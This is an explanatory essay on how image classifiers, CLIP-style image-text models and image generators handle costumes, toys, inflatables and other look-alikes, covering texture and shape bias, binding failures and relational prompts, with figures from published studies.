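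ImageNet-R labels a plush dog "dog". A classifier that does well on this benchmark can recognise a dog in cloth, plastic or ink, which is part of what a child does with a toy. But the score doesn't measure whether the classifier can tell that the dog is a toy, because a classifier that took every plush dog for a live one would still get full marks.

ImageNet is inconsistent about whether its labels cover depictions of an object. *The Many Faces of Robustness* notes that a few ImageNet categories, such as "triceratops", already contain many renditions. No photographs of a live triceratops exist, so training under that label rewards the network for naming the kind of animal depicted. A classifier that labels a person in a triceratops suit "triceratops" is using the label much as it was used in training.

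### Is the bias really towards texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation of the cue-conflict experiment. They point out that the surface patterns in those images also carried colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may not have relied on texture. Style transfer also spread the pattern over the background, so it covered far more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have led unsure participants to choose shape.

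They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that leaves edges mostly intact. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

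| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP's image network | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when fine texture was weakened, but lost nearly three-quarters when pictures were cut into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. They acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue without removing it, and that cutting up a picture adds artificial edges. They also chose most of their test pictures because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them.

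Much of the disagreement is about what to call the small-scale patterns that these older networks use. Baker and colleagues had already described them as local shape in 2018. Both sides find that the networks depend on these patterns more than people do.

The two methods also measure different things. Weakening a cue shows how well a network classifies without it, whereas a cue-conflict image shows which of two contradictory cues the network follows. A network might classify well without texture and still follow texture when it contradicts the outline. Inflatables present that contradiction, so cue-conflict tests are still relevant to them, although the reappraisal is a good reason to want better tests.

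Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the old images. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed, and their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, their top answer matched the shape in only 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. The usual measure, shape bias, hides such failures because it's a ratio. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

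Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 pictures that show shape or texture separately. They recorded the position *r* of the correct label in the network's full ranking and averaged 1/*r*, so a correct label in second place scores one half. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these pictures, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Because no picture combines the two cues, this again measures what a network can recognise, not which cue it uses when they conflict, as in a vinyl elephant.

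Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) isolate whole shape more successfully in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and another in a different arrangement, such as a wolf and an elephant. The tiles are identical in both pictures, so only their layout can distinguish the two. A network scores a point only if it recognises both objects, and random guessing among the nine categories would get both right about once in 81 tries.

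A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Doshi and colleagues tested two of the same size, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The one given ordinary training on labels scored 24 per cent, while the one from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, scored 78 per cent. The best networks approached the human score. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61 per cent. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers let patches in the middle layers exchange information only with their nearest neighbours, so it had evidently been combining distant parts of the picture.

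Making a vision model larger may also help. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their network matched human preferences for shape over texture more closely than any earlier model. However, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relation between the size of the language model inside a multimodal chat model and the chat model's preference for shape. GPT-4V, a leading system at the time, had one of the weakest shape preferences.

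The claim that image classifiers rely only on texture is therefore out of date for the best current networks, and was probably too simple for the older ones. The current networks are better at recognizing overall shape, which is the feature of a costume or an inflatable that shows what it depicts.

### Strange pictures and large training sets

Newer networks have another advantage: few kinds of image are unfamiliar to them. Blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures were once a fair test of how well a classifier handled unfamiliar images, but training sets gathered from the web are full of them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even in those sets. One rebuilds the original picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers parts of it with stickers of other objects. They tested 58 networks and 19 people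 on 16 broad categories.

The best networks clearly beat the best people when stickers or geometric shapes hid parts of the object, and did about as well as them on the mosaics. People still beat every network on the most severe version of a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines. In the late 2010s, people easily outperformed networks on distorted pictures. The newer results count against the idea that current networks only do well on what they have seen before. Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

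Accurate networks did not necessarily solve the task the way people did. Li and colleagues measured how much the networks' mistakes fell on the same pictures as people's and found values from 0 (no more overlap than chance) to about 0.4, where 1 is complete overlap. The researchers think the networks combine many cues, probably including background pixels, and so don't fail when one cue disappears.

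Using many cues helps a network handle distortions, which don't change the correct label. For example, it can still classify a bird covered in stickers if it detects enough of the bird. A costume, however, adds convincing evidence for the wrong label. In the invented example, 99 per cent of glossy things in the training set were balloons, but the glossy suits all had people inside. Using many cues helps with costumes only if some of those cues, such as shoes or a face, still indicate a person and carry enough weight.

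### Remedies and their limits

Collecting the missing examples can discourage one shortcut but may leave others. If 250 of the 500 people in the invented training set had worn glossy suits, the rule "glossy means balloon" would have been right about only 745 of the 1,000 pictures, and training would have strongly favored a better rule. The network might then have relied on shoes to identify people, and failed when a suit covered the feet.

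When Jo and Bengio trained a network on all three versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures together, the largest gap fell from 28 points to under 2. They doubted that the network had learned anything more abstract, and expected that some other alteration could open a new gap. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained a network on the distortions in LAION-C, its accuracy on pictures covered in stickers rose from 25 to 67 per cent, but they suspect it was using cues that people would consider spurious.

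Developers can also alter the training pictures so that a shortcut stops working. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made surface patterns useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the shape answer to 81 per cent of cue-conflict images, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the original photographs. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, but a model trained on both sets and then on ordinary photographs alone reached 76.7 per cent, up from 76.1 per cent with standard training.

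On the visual anagrams, however, networks trained on repainted pictures did little or no better than others. Doshi and colleagues' results suggest that this training mostly teaches a network to ignore texture, which raises its shape bias without improving its ability to recognize whole shapes. The training may be especially unhelpful for inflatables, because the surface is often the best evidence that an elephant is made of vinyl, and repainting tends to make the network ignore it.

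Carter and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions of several networks, or randomly deleting pixels during training and use. Deleting a fifth of the pixels lowered one network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 95 to 94 per cent but raised it on corrupted ones from 75 to 80. Averaging helps because separately trained networks often rely on different patterns. It doesn't correct a shortcut they all share, and if only one network in five uses the shoes as a cue, the other four will usually outweigh it in the average.

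Research on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations that the training examples leave open, suggests keeping the rival rules separate instead. Some methods train several classifiers that all fit the labelled pictures, and reward them for disagreeing about unlabelled ones. In the invented example, one classifier might rely on gloss and another on shoes. Both are right about at least 99 per cent of the training set and agree about tethered balloons and ordinary pedestrians, but they disagree about people in glossy suits. The system can then ask a human to label one of those pictures, and a single answer of "person" is enough to reject the gloss rule.

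This method only works if one of the classifiers has learned a good rule and the unlabelled pictures include some people in suits. Carter and colleagues' results suggest that very many rules fit, and two classifiers can easily disagree because one relies on the left border and the other on the right. The human also needs to know what the labels mean. Under ImageNet-R's convention, the correct label for a vinyl elephant is "elephant", so the method would keep the classifier that relies on outline and discard the one that relies on the vinyl.

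## How image-text models separate real things from look-alikes

A user can ask an image-text model whether a picture shows a real dinosaur or something that only looks like one. How well this works depends on what information the model's embeddings encode after training and whether a written question can retrieve it.

### Contrastive training and the cosine score

CLIP scores the fit between an image and a caption by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For two lists of numbers *u* and *v*,

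cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

where |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so the division makes no difference.

During training, the model turns the scores for each image into probabilities over all the captions in the batch:

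probability of a caption = exp(*k* × its score) / sum of exp(*k* × score) over all *N* captions

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true caption. A corresponding loss trains the model to identify the image that belongs to each caption. The multiplier *k* amplifies small differences in cosine. If *k* is 100 and only two captions compete, a caption whose cosine is 0.03 higher gets a probability of 95 per cent.

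The true caption therefore only has to score higher than the others in its batch. Suppose a batch of thousands of pairs includes a photograph captioned "my brother in his dinosaur suit". Few of the other captions mention dinosaurs, so a model that picks up only the word "dinosaur" will usually choose correctly. The word "suit" helps if the batch also contains a museum's dinosaur skeleton. Word order would help only if another caption used much the same words in a different order. Contrastive training thus pushes CLIP strongly to represent what is in a picture, but only weakly to represent who is dressed as what. The pressure to represent whether something is a toy or a statue falls in between, since people often mention this in captions.

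### A unit for spiders and Spider-Man

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) describes a unit in CLIP's image network that responds to spiders, to a picture of the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in a drawing or as a person in costume. A unit is one of the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and it responds to a picture when that number is high. The longer account, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), contrasts this unit with one in an older image classifier that responded to photographs of human faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

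OpenAI compared the unit to a famous cell in a human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Of the 993 cells they observed, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 to only a single person or thing, according to Zimmer's *The legend of grandmother cells continues*. One cell fired for any picture of the actress Halle Berry, including one of her dressed as the masked Catwoman, and for her written name, but not for other actresses.

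The human cell and CLIP's unit are less alike in how they respond to costumes. The human cell fired for Berry with or without the mask, so it followed the wearer. CLIP's unit follows the theme, responding to a tarantula, a man in a red and blue suit, and the villains of the Spider-Man films. Its response might help CLIP caption all these pictures, but it doesn't distinguish the animal from the person, or the person from the clothes.

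Goh and colleagues found that such units also fire, more weakly, for associated things. For example, a unit for Barack Obama responds to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to breakfast. They compare the units to topics and warn that calling them "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them.

The same breadth makes CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent. Another unit responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by increasing that unit's activation. Written words and visible objects contribute to the same total, and the model cannot reliably discount the words.

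However, a single unit is only a small part of the network. OpenAI found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there. The researchers believed CLIP spread this information over many units, perhaps as a direction in embedding space. It might store the difference between real things and look-alikes in the same way.

### A direction from real to look-alike

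Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, searched for such a direction. They collected roughly 700 images of look-alikes and 500 of real things, in 16 categories. Twelve are animals, from cats to scorpions, and the others are bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. The look-alikes include toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances of the kind Wardle and colleagues studied with faces.

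The first method used text prompts. CLIP compared each picture with two prompts, one for the real thing and one for a look-alike, and the picture was given the label of the prompt with the higher cosine similarity. The best pair was "A photo of a real {object}" and "An image of an object that looks like a {object}", with the category's name in the gap, which classified 81 per cent of the images correctly. Wording made a large difference. With "A photo of a {object} pareidolia" as the look-alike prompt, accuracy was 59 per cent, about the same as always answering "look-alike", which would be right for about 58 per cent of the images.

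They then ignored the words and worked from the images. For each category *k*, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes, averaged those of the real things, and subtracted:

*d*ₖ = (mean embedding of look-alikes in *k*) − (mean embedding of real things in *k*)

To classify pictures from one category, they used the average difference over the other 15:

*D* = (sum of the *d* of all the other categories) / 15

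An image counts as a look-alike if its cosine similarity with *D* is above a threshold. The direction used to classify elephants is computed without any pictures of elephants.

Suppose CLIP's embeddings each had two numbers instead of the 512 in this study, and the set contained only dogs, cars and elephants. The method could classify the elephants using only the dogs and cars.

| Category | Mean of real things | Mean of look-alikes | Difference |
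|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| Cars | (−0.8, 0.2) | (−0.7, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.4) |

The average difference *D* is (0, 0.4). A live elephant with embedding (0.98, 0.20) has a cosine of 0.20 with *D*, and an inflatable elephant with embedding (0.80, 0.60) has a cosine of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them.

Cohen and colleagues also combined the direction with the prompts. They moved the look-alike prompt *P*ₗ along *D* and the real prompt *P*ᵣ the opposite way, by a step size α between 0 and 1:

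new *P*ₗ = (1 − α)*P*ₗ + α*D*

new *P*ᵣ = (1 − α)*P*ᵣ − α*D*

In the example, let the real prompt be (0.96, 0.28) and the look-alike prompt (0.28, 0.96). The inflatable elephant has a cosine of 0.94 with the first and 0.80 with the second, so the prompts alone classify it as real. With α = 0.5, the real prompt moves to (0.48, −0.06) and the look-alike prompt to (0.14, 0.68). The inflatable's cosines become 0.72 and 0.75, so it is now classified as a look-alike. The live elephant is still much closer to the real prompt, at 0.95 against 0.39.

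The table gives the best accuracy for each method on the actual images.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "look-alike" | about 58% |
| One prompt and a threshold | 69% |
| Two prompts | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| Two prompts, shifted along the direction | 94% |
| One prompt, shifted along the direction | about 95% |

The direction evidently contributes more than the prompt, since the best results with a single prompt came at a step size of about 0.75, where the direction has more weight. The pair that reached 94 per cent had scored only 61 per cent before the shift, so the embeddings contained much more information about real things and look-alikes than the prompts had brought out. The children who judged sticks likewise did better without spoken questions.

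The direction also improved searches. Cohen and colleagues retrieved the five pictures closest to each prompt from Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and paid online workers to judge whether each picture showed a real member of the category, a look-alike or something else. The share of correct results rose after the shift from 66 to 83 per cent for "a photo of a real {object}" and from 37 to 72 per cent for "An image of a {object} look-alike". Searches for chance resemblances remained poor, and one prompt improved only from 18 to 38 per cent. Moving an embedding too far produced results outside the category altogether.

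In a last experiment, the researchers shifted the image embeddings that feed a captioning program. A picture of a real spider was first captioned "A close-up of a spider's web". As they shifted its embedding towards the look-alike side, the captions described a spider made from paper and then a sculpture of a spider. Shifting it the other way produced a caption about a jumping spider, and shifting a real cat's embedding far enough produced one about a ceramic cat. These captions help show what the direction means, but they don't measure accuracy, because they changed with the shift whether or not the result was true. The paper also gives only four examples.

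### What the direction measures

The best evidence that CLIP represents a general distinction between real things and look-alikes is the transfer between categories. A direction computed partly from cars and houses also helps with scorpions, which it would not do if each category had its own unrelated signs of being fake. Cohen and colleagues also varied the materials, colours, viewpoints and lighting so that none of these alone would identify the look-alikes.

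But style could transfer between categories just as well. A drawing of a scorpion and a drawing of a house both have ink lines and blank paper, and toys and statues may tend to appear indoors or against plain backgrounds. Goh and colleagues had already found units in CLIP that respond to how a picture was drawn, rendered or photographed. A direction that mainly separated outdoor photographs of animals from everything else would do well on many of these images. Cohen and colleagues report accuracy for all the look-alikes together, so it is unclear how much of the 88 per cent comes from the drawings. A stricter test would use only photographs, in closely matched pairs such as a live dog and a plush dog on the same lawn.

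The highest figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several thresholds and chose the best, and the tables give each prompt pair's result at its best step size. For one pair, one table lists that step size as 0.4 and another as 0.04. All the classification results come from one small version of CLIP, a model from 2021. Newer image-text models may separate real things from look-alikes better, or store the difference in another form.

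The paper does not list costumes or inflatables among its kinds of look-alike. Inflatable animals are close to the toys in the set, so it would be surprising if the direction failed on them completely. Costumes are harder to cover, because the figure in the dinosaur suit is a look-alike dinosaur but a real person. The direction barely depends on the category, so on its own it gives nearly the same score whether the question is about dinosaurs or people. It would group the figure with the plush dinosaur and the tethered balloon, which is correct for dinosaurs but misses that the figure is also a real person.

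### Which animal is in the costume?

A model must represent both the person and the dinosaur, but it also needs binding to tell which of them is the wearer. A *bag of words* is a representation that records which words or things are present but not how they are arranged. If a text's embedding were the sum of its words' embeddings, "a dog dressed as a person" and "a person dressed as a dog" would have exactly the same embedding. Every image would then fit both captions equally well, even a clear photo of a spaniel in a waistcoat.

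Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *When are Lemons Purple?* that CLIP often behaves as if its text network added up words, although the network does not literally do so. They put photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side, making 494 pairs, and had CLIP choose among five colours to complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is …". CLIP was right 93 per cent of the time when the picture showed one object. When it showed two, CLIP was right 1 per cent of the time and chose the other object's colour 93 per cent of the time, for example purple for a lemon next to an aubergine.

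Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time, so CLIP was not merely confused. Yamada and colleagues' explanation is that "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, which leaves the aubergine unexplained. Adding "purple" covers part of the aubergine, so "purple lemon" matches the whole picture better than "yellow lemon" does. They call this *concept association bias* and measure it as

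bias = (share choosing the other object's colour − share choosing the right colour + 1) / 2

which is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for one that always swaps. CLIP scored 0.96, and versions with larger or smaller image networks scored about the same.

If the explanation is right, the bias should disappear when colours are not typical of their objects. The researchers generated pictures that paired, for example, a red lemon with a green aubergine. CLIP chose the right colour 44 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 52 per cent of the time, close to an even split. It evidently detected both colours but not which object each belonged to.

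The same bias appeared with parts, such as a cat's tail or a person's clothes. Clothes are similar to costumes, but the experiment didn't include any costumes. By analogy, if a clown stood next to a police officer, CLIP might score "the clown is wearing a badge" higher than "the clown is wearing a red nose", because "clown" already implies the nose.

OFA, which learns by producing text piece by piece instead of by matching embeddings, did not have this problem. It chose the right colour 86 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 8 per cent. Yamada and colleagues also added layers to CLIP that process the image and the question together, and trained them on questions about pictures. With naturally coloured fruit, right answers rose from 1 to 35 per cent. With unnaturally coloured fruit, they fell from 44 to 22 per cent, and most answers were now colours that appeared nowhere in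 the picture. The extra training apparently taught the model to rely on the usual colours of things like lemons, a shortcut that would mislead it about costumes.

Winoground is one of two well-known tests for the same weakness with word order. Each item has two images and two captions made from exactly the same words in a different order. To get the full "group" score, a model must match both captions to the right images and both images to the right captions, so both correct pairs must outscore both incorrect ones. Random scores would do this one time in six. Yamada and colleagues report a score of 7 per cent for CLIP. Some failures may have other causes, because later researchers found that Winoground also requires common sense and the ability to spot small objects in blurry pictures.

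The ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order) includes items whose wrong caption has the right words but swaps the attributes. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that two versions of CLIP chose the right caption in 61 and 62 per cent of these items, where guessing gives 50. A SigLIP model got 48 per cent. A network from SigLIP did well on the visual anagrams that test whole shape, so a model can apparently see a costume's outline correctly and still match the costume to the wrong wearer. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained partly on deliberately confusing captions, reached 72 per cent on the ARO items.

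Even that improvement may overstate how well a model binds. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can solve some of these benchmarks without looking at the image, because people are unlikely to write the wrong caption. For example, few captions describe a desk on a cat. Likewise, if the web has more captions about dogs dressed as people than about people dressed as dogs, a model could often be right by favouring the more common phrase. A fair test needs photographs of both arrangements and pairs as rare as the cat and the tapir.

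### An argument from geometry

Kang and colleagues argue that better training data cannot fully solve the problem, because any model that scores matches by the cosine between one image embedding and one text embedding will fail at binding. Their proof has three steps. Let *i*(*x*) be the embedding of a picture of object *x*, and *t*(*a*) the embedding of a word for attribute *a*.

A picture of two objects should match each of them and nothing else. If the embeddings of all objects are spread out evenly, the best place for the picture is halfway between the two:

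*i*(*x*, *y*) = [*i*(*x*) + *i*(*y*)] / |*i*(*x*) + *i*(*y*)|

A red car should still be closer to other cars than to anything else, so its colour can move it only slightly, and the move should be towards the word "red":

*i*(*x* with *a*) = (1 − δ)*i*(*x*) + *p* *t*(*a*)

where δ is small and *p* sets the size of the move. The same formula, with *q* in place of *p*, describes an object with attribute *b*. Combining the two steps, and leaving out the rescaling to length 1, gives

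*i*(*x* with *a*, *y* with *b*) = (1 − δ)[*i*(*x*) + *i*(*y*)] + *p* *t*(*a*) + *q* *t*(*b*)

When an embedding is a sum of object and attribute vectors, swapping attributes between the objects doesn't change it, so a red car with a black ball has the same embedding as a black car with a red ball. A dog in a costume beside a person in everyday clothes would likewise be indistinguishable from an undressed dog beside a person in a costume.

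The proof depends on its assumptions more than the word "cannot" suggests. Its first step requires only that a picture of a car and a ball match "car" better than "banana", and many points near the midpoint meet that requirement. A network could place a red car with a black ball slightly to one side of the midpoint and a black car with a red ball slightly to the other. Kang and colleagues show that random disturbances don't make binding possible, but a shift learned for particular pairings would not be random. The argument gives good reason to expect that information about binding will be faint in such a space, but it doesn't show that there can be none.

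Experiments fit this weaker reading. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced the technique behind the image generator DALL·E 2, reports that pictures rebuilt from CLIP embeddings often mixed up objects and their attributes. Yet Kang and colleagues recovered much of the missing information from CLIP itself. They computed a cosine for every patch of the image with every word, rather than one for the whole image and caption, and trained a small network on the resulting grids, using about 20,000 examples. On a two-choice test made from fruit photographs, accuracy rose from 63 to 96 per cent. On a harder test with coloured shapes, where guessing gives 25 per cent, it rose from 20 to 40. CLIP's networks had therefore retained some information about which colour was where, but it was lost either in the single embedding or in the cosine comparison.

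Kang and colleagues extend the argument to negation, which matters to anyone who searches for costumes with "not a real dinosaur". Under their requirements, the embedding of "not a dinosaur" must point in the opposite direction from that of "dinosaur". Reversing two embeddings leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a dinosaur" and "not a cow" are only as close as "dinosaur" and "cow". They should be close together, because both descriptions are true of almost everything. Kang and colleagues also report that search engines based on CLIP return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat".

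### Combinations seen and unseen

Pearson and colleagues compared CLIP with two models that use words and images differently. ViLT processes a caption's words and an image's patches together in one network, so it can relate a particular word to a particular patch before it gives a score. The Diffusion Classifier repurposes Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to choose among captions. It adds noise to the image, has the generator estimate that noise once for each candidate caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error.

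The researchers used computer-drawn cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in eight colours, which rules out the background cues that image classifiers exploit. They trained each model further on some combinations of shape and colour and withheld others. For example, a model might be trained on red spheres and grey cubes, then tested on a red cube. This requires the same ability as recognising a tapir costume on a cat after seeing cats and tapir costumes separately, but the images are much simpler.

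With one object in the picture, the Diffusion Classifier labelled 99 per cent of the unseen combinations correctly, CLIP 91 per cent and ViLT 77 per cent. With two objects, each model had to choose among five labels, two of which mismatched the picture's colours and shapes. In a separate test, the label described which shape was to the left or right of the other, and the wrong labels included the correct one reversed. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time in these last two tests.

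| Model after additional training | Colours, seen combinations | Colours, unseen combinations | Left and right, seen combinations | Left and right, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76% | 23% | 72% | 35% |
| ViLT | 99.9% | 83% | 23% | 26% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 52% | 73% | 35% | 38% |

The fall in CLIP's accuracy from 76 to 23 per cent is what Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument predicts for a system that stores combinations one by one. CLIP was right 80 per cent of the time when the wrong labels came only from the unseen combinations and did not swap colours and shapes. So it could identify which things were present, but failed when it had to match colours to shapes.

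ViLT's 83 per cent shows that a neural network can bind colours to new shapes fairly well, at least in pictures this simple. The Diffusion Classifier's result is harder to interpret, because it did better on unseen combinations than on seen ones. Pearson and colleagues suspect the unseen set contained fewer of the colours it tends to confuse, such as yellow and brown. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) examined such classifiers on ten existing benchmarks and also reached a qualified conclusion.

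A costume is a relation between two things, like left and right, and none of the models handled left and right reliably in new combinations. CLIP's text embeddings suggest a reason. When Pearson and colleagues plotted them, "cube left sphere", "sphere right cube", "sphere left cube" and "cube right sphere" formed one tight cluster, although the first two describe one scene and the last two describe its mirror image. Additional training separated the two meanings for the cube and sphere, but not for most other pairs of shapes.

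## Image generators asked to draw costumes and new combinations

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, used OpenAI's 2022 image generator DALL-E 2 to see her cat in costumes. DALL-E 2 drew a robot costume well, with a boxy fabric middle, striped leggings and a hat with a tiny antenna. But when she asked for a "relaxed tortoiseshell cat wearing a giraffe costume", it drew a giraffe with a very short neck, wearing a plush giraffe onesie with a hood, cuffs and a zip. When she asked for a black cat in a turtle costume, it drew a black turtle with a fabric shell and slightly pawlike feet.

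Other costumes were on a cat but looked like nothing in particular. The scorpion costumes had ears, cow horns, bee stripes and wings, but no claws or scorpion's tail. One tapir costume had a unicorn horn and a row of black spikes, and another was a yellow robe with three floppy green horns. But when Shane asked for a tapir wearing a tapir costume, DALL-E 2 drew a very recognisable tapir in a black and white tunic.

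DALL-E 2 failed in different ways on the giraffe and tapir costumes. In the giraffe picture, the costume depicted the right animal, but the wearer was no longer a cat. In the tapir pictures, the wearer was still a cat, but DALL-E 2 failed to turn a tapir's features into clothing, even though it could evidently draw a tapir. The picture of a tapir in a tapir costume doesn't show that it could handle costumes, because a generator that always replaced the wearer with the costume's animal would also draw a tapir there.

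Shane chose which pictures to publish, so they don't show how often DALL-E 2 made these mistakes. The post also includes no inflatables. The pictures are still rare direct evidence about costumes. Most controlled experiments on image generators used simpler combinations.

### From a prompt to a picture

Researchers have often studied Stable Diffusion because its code and weights are public. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg describe how its first version works in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023). It represents a picture as a small grid of numbers and removes noise from this grid instead of from the pixels. CLIP's text network turns the prompt into a series of embeddings, roughly one for each word. The noise-estimating network combines these embeddings with the picture in *cross-attention* layers.

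In a cross-attention layer, the network computes how well each place in the picture matches each word, and turns the results into weights:

weight of a word at a place = exp(its match) / sum of exp(match) over all the words

Each place then receives a mixture of information from the words in proportion to these weights. If the region where the cat's head should go gives "cat" a weight of 0.4 and "giraffe" a weight of 0.5, the network will probably draw something giraffe-like there. The formula doesn't limit a word to one place, so "giraffe" can shape both the hood and the head. The network has to learn to keep them apart during training.

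DALL-E 2 is built differently but also depends on CLIP. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, describe it as using the similarity between CLIP's embeddings to steer a diffusion model towards pictures that fit the prompt. Because CLIP is poor at binding, it may score a giraffe in a giraffe onesie nearly as high as a cat in one for Shane's prompt.

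### Words that describe too much

In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin and colleagues (2022) gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a fish and a gold ingot", in which "gold" describes only the ingot. DALL-E 2 drew a gold ingot and a golden fish. When they gave it "a fish and an ingot", it drew no golden fish. They call this spread of a property from one thing to another *concept leakage*.

The researchers generated 12 pictures for each prompt and for a control prompt with slightly different wording. In six pairs of prompts, a word describing one thing could also suit the other. Both things had the property in 97.2 per cent of the pictures, compared with 15.2 per cent for the controls. In ten more pairs, the name of one thing could affect how the other looked. For example, "a zebra and a street" produced pedestrian crossings, while "a zebra and a gravel street" did not. Such effects appeared in 92.5 per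 cent of the pictures, compared with 6.6 per cent for the controls.

In one of these prompts, Rassin and colleagues asked for food and a cone hat. The food included ice-cream cones, which disappeared when they asked for a birthday hat instead. The giraffe in the giraffe onesie looks like the same fault, where "giraffe" describes both the wearer and the costume. Leakage explains the tapir costumes less well, because almost no tapir features appeared on either the cat or its clothes.

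Rassin and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke leakage, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary requests. More explicit wording usually helped. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" tended to produce both the animal and a baseball bat, but "fruit bat" produced only the animal. In preliminary tests, DALL-E mini, a much smaller generator, showed no leakage, and Stable Diffusion showed less than DALL-E 2. The researchers suspect that these models looked better only because they often ignored parts of the prompt.

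### Relations and the captions behind them

To draw a costume correctly, a generator also has to get the relation between wearer and costume right. Conwell and Ullman tested DALL-E 2 on 15 simpler relations, eight of them physical (such as "in", "on" and "under") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). They made 75 prompts by randomly combining the relations with objects and agents, generated 18 pictures for each, and had 169 people select the pictures that matched the prompt.

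On average, people judged that 22.2 per cent of the pictures matched their prompts. The average was 16.9 per cent for physical relations and 28.4 per cent for those involving agents, although people may have been generous about what counts as "helping". Results for a single relation varied widely: 87 per cent of pictures matched "a child touching a bowl", but 11 per cent matched "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman suspect that the successes came from seeing many pictures of children with bowls and of spoons in cups, rather than from a general grasp of "touching" or "in".

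Lovering and Pavlick (2023) could test this suspicion in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* because they had access to the training captions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used a program to search about 1.3 billion captions for subject-verb-object combinations, such as "dog, chase, ball". They then generated one picture for each of 769 prompts. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

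For relations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, the results fit the formula

predicted rating = constant + 0.31 × log₁₀(count + 1) + adjustments for the separate words

where the count is the number of captions that the program found with that relation. A relation that appeared about ten times as often therefore scored about 0.31 higher, which is a large difference on this scale. Of the 26 relations with more than 100 captions, 18 produced successful pictures. When rare relations failed, often only one of the two things appeared, much as Shane's giraffe picture had no cat in it.

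Lovering and Pavlick's detailed results only partly support their abstract's suggestion that a horse riding an astronaut is hard to draw because pictures of astronauts riding horses are common. When the captions never contained the requested relation, the frequency of its reverse had no significant effect. The usual roles of the individual words mattered more. For example, a ball chasing a dog is hard to draw partly because captions so often describe balls as things that others chase, throw or hold.

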